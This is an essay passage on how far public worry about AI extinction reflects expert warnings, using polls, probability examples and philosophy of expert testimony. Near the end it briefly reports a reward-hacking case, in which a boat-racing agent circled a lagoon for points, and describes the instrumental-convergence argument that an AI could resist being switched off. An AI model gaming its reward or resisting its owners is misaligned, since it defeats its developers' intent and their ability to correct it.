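A rough calculation can show how much of the public's concern the warnings could account for. Multiply the share of people they reached by the effect on each person reached. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose half of the public has heard a warning, and hearing it raises the share who are concerned by 10 percentage points:

0.5 × 10 points = 5 points

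If 45% of the public is concerned, the warnings would explain 5 of those 45 points, or one-ninth. If everyone had heard them, they would explain 10. Warnings that reached only half of the public would have to raise concern by 90 points among the people who heard them to explain all 45, far larger than any effect found in an experiment.

Ten points is a high estimate for the effect of a single exposure. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had an effect equivalent to about 6 or 7 points, and after an hour with Soares, the share of his audience who put the risk at 40% or more rose by 8 points. If the warnings raised concern by 6 points among the people they reached, and they reached half of the public, they would explain 3 points.

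We can also work backwards from the rise in negative views of AI in September 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If that news caused the whole three-point rise, it raised negative views by about 4 points (3 ÷ 0.69) among those who followed it. This is close to the experimental results, but that may be a coincidence, because the rise is so uncertain and so much else was happening.

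The calculation treats the warnings as a single exposure, although people have been hearing them since 2014. Five warnings that each added 5 points would add 25, more than half of the 45, if none of the effect faded. If half of the accumulated effect faded before each new warning arrived, the total could never pass 10 points, however many warnings there were:

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10

The answer therefore depends heavily on how long the effects last, which the experiments didn't measure. Diminishing returns would lower the total further.

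The calculation also assumes that the people reached are typical. Suppose half the public follows the news and has already heard the argument, so a warning would raise their concern by only 2 points. A warning would raise the other half's concern by 18 points, but they never see one. The average potential effect is still 10 points, but the actual rise across the public is 0.5 × 2, or 1 point. The Harvard results suggest that something like this could happen, since the people who had heard least were the easiest to persuade.

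Other omissions would make the result too low. It leaves out people who picked up the idea second-hand from friends or jokes, and the possibility of a cascade, in which a claim becomes more convincing as more people repeat it. It also leaves out warnings that had no immediate effect but made people readier to believe later ones, or to take a break-in at a technology company as a sign of worse to come.

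The most serious limitation is that nobody in the experiments was as new to the subject as people were before 2014. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a decade of warnings from famous people, as well as *The Terminator*. The experiments measure only what one more warning adds. If the earliest warnings caused most of the concern, by turning a film plot into something that serious people said on the news, their effect is already part of the control group's answers, and the 5 points in the example leave it out.

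## Whether agreement between the public and experts confirms the risk

Supporters of the warnings sometimes cite polls as evidence that the danger is real. Researchers who study AI think it could end humanity, and much of the public worries about the same thing. This apparent agreement supports the warnings only if the two groups really do agree and the public is doing more than repeating what experts told it.

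### How far they agree

In late 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of specialists, which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered. The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute held a long forecasting tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median estimate |
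|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 5% |
| AI specialists (forecasting tournament) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (forecasting tournament) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| American adults (Public First) | March 2023 | Extinction within a century | 1% |
| American adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | Extinction by 2100 | 15% |

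One pollster's median estimate for the public is three times the researchers' figure, while the other's is a fifth of it, probably because the two pollsters offered different answer options. Individual answers also varied widely around the median. In the June poll, very high answers pulled the mean up to 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of Americans would have answered exactly zero. Rethink Priorities concluded only that public estimates were "not obviously very out of step" with those of researchers who worry about AI.

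In the same poll, 59% agreed with the extinction statement. That is even weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, because someone who puts the chance at 1% can call the risk a global priority as readily as someone who puts it at 90%.

Experts also disagree widely with each other. Rethink Priorities cites estimates of the risk ranging from 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to more than 90% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Newer estimates come mostly from individuals such as Evan Hubinger, who speak up because they are worried, so these estimates can't show whether the typical researcher's view has changed since 2023.

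Experts and the public disagree about AI in general. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 short scenarios, which ranged from AI promoting innovation to AI considering humans a threat. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

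This disagreement is some evidence that the public isn't simply copying experts, because then it should have picked up their optimism too. But people could be copying mainly the warnings, since a scientist who predicts the end of the world is more likely to appear on television than one who expects modest benefits.

### When a second opinion adds evidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. (This is their confidence that the danger is real, not their estimate of how likely extinction is.) They then hear that experts have issued a warning. Their new odds are the old odds multiplied by the warning's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

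With invented numbers, let the experts' warning have a ratio of 3. Let the public be worried with a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 2:

- Before any evidence: odds of 1 to 9, or 10%
- After the experts' warning: 3 to 9, or 25%
- After an independent public judgement: 6 to 9, or 40%

The last step is valid only if the two reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one report gives no further information about the other. Such reports can still agree most of the time. Two good thermometers in the same room nearly always match because both respond to the temperature. They would also match if someone had wired the second display to the first, but then reading the second would add no information.

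In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other should side with the one who has more supporters. His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because they share his opinions, each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

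Goldman's proof splits the combined evidence into two parts. If X is the first person's belief in a claim and Y is the second person's belief in it, then:

P(X and Y | true) ÷ P(X and Y | false) = [P(X | true) ÷ P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) ÷ P(Y | X, false)]

The first bracket is the evidence from the first person alone, and the second is what the other person adds. A blind follower is certain to agree whether the first person is right or wrong, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and changes nothing. Someone who agrees only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first person is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second person adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

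Now let the public adopt the experts' view automatically 80% of the time and judge for itself the other 20%. If the danger is real, the chance that the public joins the experts in worrying is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. If it isn't, the chance is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The public's ratio falls from 2 to 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07, and the final probability is about 26% instead of 40%. Other rates of copying give these results:

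| How often the public copies experts | Public's likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 40% |
| 20% of the time | 1.55 | 34% |
| 50% of the time | 1.23 | 29% |
| 80% of the time | 1.07 | 26% |
| Always | 1.00 | 25% |

Most of the value disappears early. Copying half the time removes 11 of the 15 points that an independent public would have added.

The real rate of copying is probably well below 80%, because experiments found that reading a warning changes few people's answers, and Monmouth's respondents were about equally worried whether or not they had heard much about AI. But people who don't copy experts may still not be responding to whether AI is dangerous. A man who has feared intelligent machines since he saw *The Terminator* as a boy would be equally afraid today whether AI were dangerous or harmless, so his likelihood ratio is 1, the same as a blind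 follower's.

The evidence from old polls helps the warnings' supporters less than it seems to. Fear that existed before the warnings can't have come from them, but the older it is, the less it can have to do with what AI systems are actually like. Pessimism about AI barely changed between 1987 and 2023, and concern about extinction fell after the spring of 2023 while the systems improved. Neither result suggests that the public follows the technology closely and adjusts its estimate of the risk. The growing pessimism since early 2025 is more consistent with that, though much of it concerns jobs and daily life.

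### Followers who choose well

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (a Portuguese-language survey of the debate), illustrate his reply with the example of a weather forecaster. Suppose many sensible people in a city believe whatever one meteorologist predicts. None of them can forecast the weather, but they have seen how often she was right and may be good at judging forecasters. A newcomer who learns that they all rely on her has a new reason to trust her forecast.

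Coady is right that a following can be evidence about the leader, but his example works because people in the city find out every day whether the forecast was correct. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so the public can't have learned from experience which AI researchers predict it well. The public can judge other things about them, such as whether they have given up money to speak, and Americans do trust independent experts more than AI companies. Their deference is therefore slight evidence of who is honest, but hardly any evidence of whose predictions are right.

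Forecasts on related questions can partly substitute for the missing record. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and the AI specialists put it at about 9%. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had the best general record but were the most mistaken here, which weakens the case for preferring their very low estimate of extinction, although forecasters can misjudge the speed of AI progress without misjudging its dangers.

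Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with the economics of information cascades, in which people decide one after another, after seeing what earlier people chose. Suppose two researchers have signed a letter. A third has doubts, but reasons that two opinions outweigh her one, and signs. A fourth learns nothing from her signature, because she would have signed whatever she privately thought. He therefore follows the first two as well. Hundreds of signatures could then contain only as much information as the first two. An anonymous survey avoids this because respondents can't see each other's answers, which makes the AI Impacts median better evidence than the signatures on the extinction statement.

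Finnur Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues more generally that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth, other things being equal, when they don't simply take each other's word. An expert who hears a colleague's argument and evaluates it herself still counts as autonomous. His model is a doctor who gives a second opinion based only on the symptoms and test results, setting aside the first doctor's diagnosis.

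His proof assumes that closely connected experts and autonomous ones are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since connected experts agree more often overall, their extra agreement must fall on false claims, making them look unreliable. If we instead assume that both groups are equally likely to agree on false claims, the result reverses. The case for autonomy therefore needs a reason beyond the mathematics to think that independent checking catches mistakes, as it surely often does.

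Jennifer Lackey made a more radical objection in 2013. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, presents it through a student who cheats in a logic exam. The student sees that Anna has given one answer and that Beth and Chad have given the other, but then remembers that Chad copied from Beth. Most philosophers would say that Chad's answer now counts for nothing. Lackey argues that it depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or chose her because he knew she was good at logic, his answer adds some support. If he copied without thinking, his answer is worthless because he was less rational than the other two, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

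Most people who worry about AI because an expert does fall between these two Chads. They have some idea who Geoffrey Hinton is and why he might know, but few have checked his reasoning. On Lackey's view, each person's agreement adds a little evidence that the risk is real.

Barnett answers Lackey with a hypothetical case in which the agreement of millions counts for no more than one person's opinion. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people do it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. A chicken walks past, and Dawn says it is female while the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider male and female equally likely, because the millions are all using one method and it is no more reliable than Dawn's. Counting opinions would instead make the onlooker almost certain that the chicken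 was male. None of the millions is irrational or copying anyone, so Lackey's explanation doesn't cover the case.

Barnett proposes that another person's opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already knew. You could have predicted the part of YouGov's 46% that reflects a general readiness to worry, so by the same reasoning only the rest can be evidence about AI.

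### Juries

The Marquis de Condorcet proved mathematically in 1785 that a large group can be wiser than any of its members. If voters choose between two answers, judge independently, and are each more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

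Applied to polls of thousands, this would be extraordinarily strong evidence, so it matters that none of the theorem's conditions clearly holds.

The first is competence. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, because adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong than right. There is no direct way to check whether ordinary people do better than chance on a question about the future of humanity. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that one in five American adults believed in 2023 that some existing AI systems were already sentient, a view that few specialists held.

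On timing, though, the public may have done better than the specialists. Zhang and Dafoe's median respondent in 2018 thought machines would more likely than not outperform people at most work by 2028. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave roughly comparable machines an even chance of arriving by 2061, and by 2023 researchers had brought that date forward to 2047. That moved the specialists' estimate closer to the public's, but the public could have made a lucky guess with no idea how hard the problem was.

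The second condition is independence, and correlated errors do great damage to the theorem. Suppose that half the time all 101 voters follow the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judge separately. The majority is then right about 79% of the time:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% = 79%

Adding a million voters could never raise this above 80%. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, which uses jury theorems to examine how much dependence harms a majority, notes that a dependent group can even be less competent than its members. For example, three people might all be right together 40% of the time, while the other 60% of the time only one of them, chosen at random, is right. Each person is then right 60% of the time (40% + 20%), but the majority is right only 40% of the time.

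The third condition is that voters answer a single question with two possible answers. Polls on AI ask many questions, and whether the majority sides with the warnings depends on the question. Most Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but in the poll Jain describes, only 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Someone who applied the theorem to the second poll would have to conclude that extinction is almost certainly unlikely. People who cite public opinion in support of the warnings seldom cite that result.

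How dangerous AI is depends on how hard it is to control, which few people can judge, and on whether the companies building it will take enough care. The public may have more to offer on the second question, because nearly everyone has some experience of how companies behave when safety costs money, and they didn't get it from AI researchers. Half of Americans expect developers of advanced AI to use minimal safeguards. That expectation is evidence about one premise of the experts' argument, and it is more independent of the experts than the public's answer about extinction. It is still weak evidence, because people distrust many industries that turn out to be reasonably safe.

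### Did the experts hear the same stories?

The example so far assumes that the experts' ratio is 3. But experts grew up with the same films as everyone else. If those films frightened both groups, their agreement has a common cause unrelated to the danger. Goldman thought such links were widespread, since people in the same field often take their ideas from the same third person even if they never influence each other.

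Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, use the example of two doctors who give the same diagnosis to distinguish three kinds of link between sources. The doctors may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. All three links make agreement more likely, but they affect its value as evidence differently. For AI, the test results would be incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, the conversation would be the warnings, and the training would be a shared culture that includes *Frankenstein* and *2001*. Earlier experiments found that people tend to miss the redundancy when sources share the same evidence, so they can treat ten commentators discussing one break-in as ten separate reasons to worry.

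Pilditch and colleagues also show that the standard probability methods break down when sources influence each other through a network, because influence can then loop back to its source. That describes this case fairly well, since journalists quote researchers, voters read journalists, and executives read polls. The worked example simplifies this by using a single copying rate, which no real data could supply.

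Fiction and expert opinion about AI were mixed from the start. Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control eventually, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*", a novel from 1872. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and illustrated the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice and a horror story about a magic paw that grants wishes too literally. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the idea of a technological singularity, was a professor of mathematics and computer science who also wrote science fiction.

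Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by robotics and AI researchers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In that pattern, a corrupt present gives way to a perfect new world, and people leave their weak bodies for better ones. Geraci writes mainly about promises of salvation, so his account applies at least as much to the hope that AI will solve everything as to the fear that it will kill everyone.

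In a 2024 article, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build human-level AI grew out of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. Optimists and pessimists in these movements share the belief that superhuman AI is coming and will decide humanity's fate. If Gebru and Torres are right, the head of an AI company and a campaigner who wants to shut it down are not independent sources when they both describe AI as a threat to the species, since they may have learned the idea on the same internet forums.

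A shared origin would not make every expert a reflector. Alves and Posselt describe a case from Lackey in which two specialists read the same new book and each accept its conclusion. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one opinion, because each used their own expertise to judge the book and could have rejected it. In the same way, a researcher might first meet the idea of a machine takeover in a film, examine it for twenty years and decide that it holds up. That researcher is not a reflector if they would have dropped the idea had it failed the examination.

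Parts of the technical case for the risk don't depend on ideas from films. The instrumental convergence argument holds that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and acquires resources, so a machine could resist its owners without hating them. Another argument is that programs pursue the goal they were given, which may not be the one their makers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could keep scoring by circling and hitting the same targets, and it did this, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race.

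The behaviour of the boat in the lagoon was real, and no story about robots influenced it. But the argument from that behaviour to human extinction takes several more steps, and researchers have not observed the later ones. At those steps, a familiar plot could make the conclusion seem better supported than it is.

If experts' fear came mainly from films, it would also be hard to explain why they disagree so much. Gary Marcus and Hinton, for example, disagree about the risk, though they have presumably seen the same films. Severin Field looked for other explanations in a survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025. The experts fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the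 least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

This may mean that sceptical experts haven't studied the arguments, as people who warn about AI can argue. But experts who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and those who do find a small literature written by a few people. We would expect a cluster of experts to share both the vocabulary and the fear if the arguments are good, but also if those experts were following one of Goldman's gurus. Reading the arguments and rejecting them would be the best sign of independence, but the survey gives little indication of how many experts have done that.

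Field's result also affects how to interpret the AI Impacts median. If most researchers have never heard of one of the central arguments for the danger, their estimates can't simply repeat it, but it isn't clear what they are based on. Some researchers will have worked out similar arguments for themselves, and others may draw on the same headlines and half-remembered films as the public when asked about extinction.

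The cost of a shared source can be calculated in the same way as the cost of copying. Suppose that the experts' ratio of 3 came from a 0.6 chance of a warning if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. Now suppose that half the time stories alone would have led them to warn, whatever the truth:

- If the danger is real: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
- If it isn't: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.33, so the experts' warning raises the probability from 10% to only 13%, instead of 25%. Critics who say the public copied its fear from experts are challenging the less important part of the evidence. If they could show that the experts' own fear came largely from stories, they would weaken the evidence more, and much of the fear the public had copied from the experts would lose its value as evidence too.

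### What tracing a belief to its source can show

Even if critics showed that both groups' beliefs came entirely from fiction or marketing, they would not have shown that AI is safe. A belief with that origin has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence either way. In the example, someone who learned this about both groups should go from 40% back to the 10% they started with. Going to zero would be the genetic fallacy, rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

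Where a fear came from doesn't settle whether it is justified, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, long before any physicist knew how to make one. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Dismissing his fears because he got the idea from a novel would have been a serious mistake, since he based his belief that a bomb could work on physics that others could check.

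Debunking can push the probability of the risk below its starting point in one way, by showing that every warning was a marketing stunt. If AI were dangerous, we would expect at least some well-informed people to warn about it sincerely, so the absence of sincere warnings would be evidence of safety. But even several of the harshest critics accept that many of the people giving warnings are sincere.

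The starting estimate needs the same scrutiny. A person who starts at 10% may have got that figure from films, and if so, returning to it doesn't remove the films' influence. The starting estimate also affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Two people who start with very different estimates will still differ widely after seeing the same evidence, so learning that experts and the public agree does little to bring the two closer. For that, they would have to discuss the arguments about AI systems that led to their different estimates.

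The same tests apply to reassurance. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, because interests can affect judgement without anyone noticing. An executive who sells chips for AI, or an investor whose companies would have to follow new safety rules, would probably call the fear overblown whether or not it was. If so, their reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a listener's estimate of the risk.

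A whole field can also be biased, and Goldman thinks outsiders find this harder to detect than one person's financial interest. A research community may overstate its findings to attract funding. Safety researchers get grants because AI might be dangerous, while many more AI researchers have careers that depend on the public continuing to accept AI. Outsiders who suspect only one of these groups of bias need a reason for treating them differently.

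Dismissals can also spread by repetition. Someone who calls the danger "just science fiction" because a confident commentator did so is a reflector in Goldman's sense, and each further person who repeats the remark adds little evidence. The comparison with fiction is also partly a story itself, about foolish crowds who panic over every new machine. By contrast, Marcus's doubts about extinction carry more weight than an AI executive's, because he constantly attacks the companies and gains nothing from their success, although he does have a reputation as a sceptic to protect. Anyone can examine his reasons, as they can Hinton's.
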